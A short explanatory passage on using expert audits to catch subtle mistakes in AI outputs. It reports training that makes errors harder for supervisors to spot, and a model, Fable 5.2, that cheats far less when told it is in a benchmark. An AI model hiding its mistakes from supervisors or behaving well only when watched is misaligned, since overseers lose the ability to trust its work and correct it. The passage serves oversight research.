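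Expert audits can reveal mistakes that ordinary supervisors miss. Suppose experts check 100 randomly chosen outputs that the supervisor approved. In the original example, they would find about 12 or 13 mistakes. After training made every mistake subtle, they would find about 26, even though the supervisor's approval rate rose from 80% to 94%. There is little direct evidence on audits during training, but Wen and colleagues exposed the problem in their study by comparing approval with an answer key. The experts need enough time and skill to catch subtle mistakes, so audits can't help with tasks that are beyond everyone.

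Audits are also unreliable if the model behaves differently during them. When peralice added one line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior, its cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The test took only a couple of days and peralice calls the findings tentative, but they are a good reason to audit a random sample of ordinary work, chosen after the model has finished it, instead of setting a separate test.
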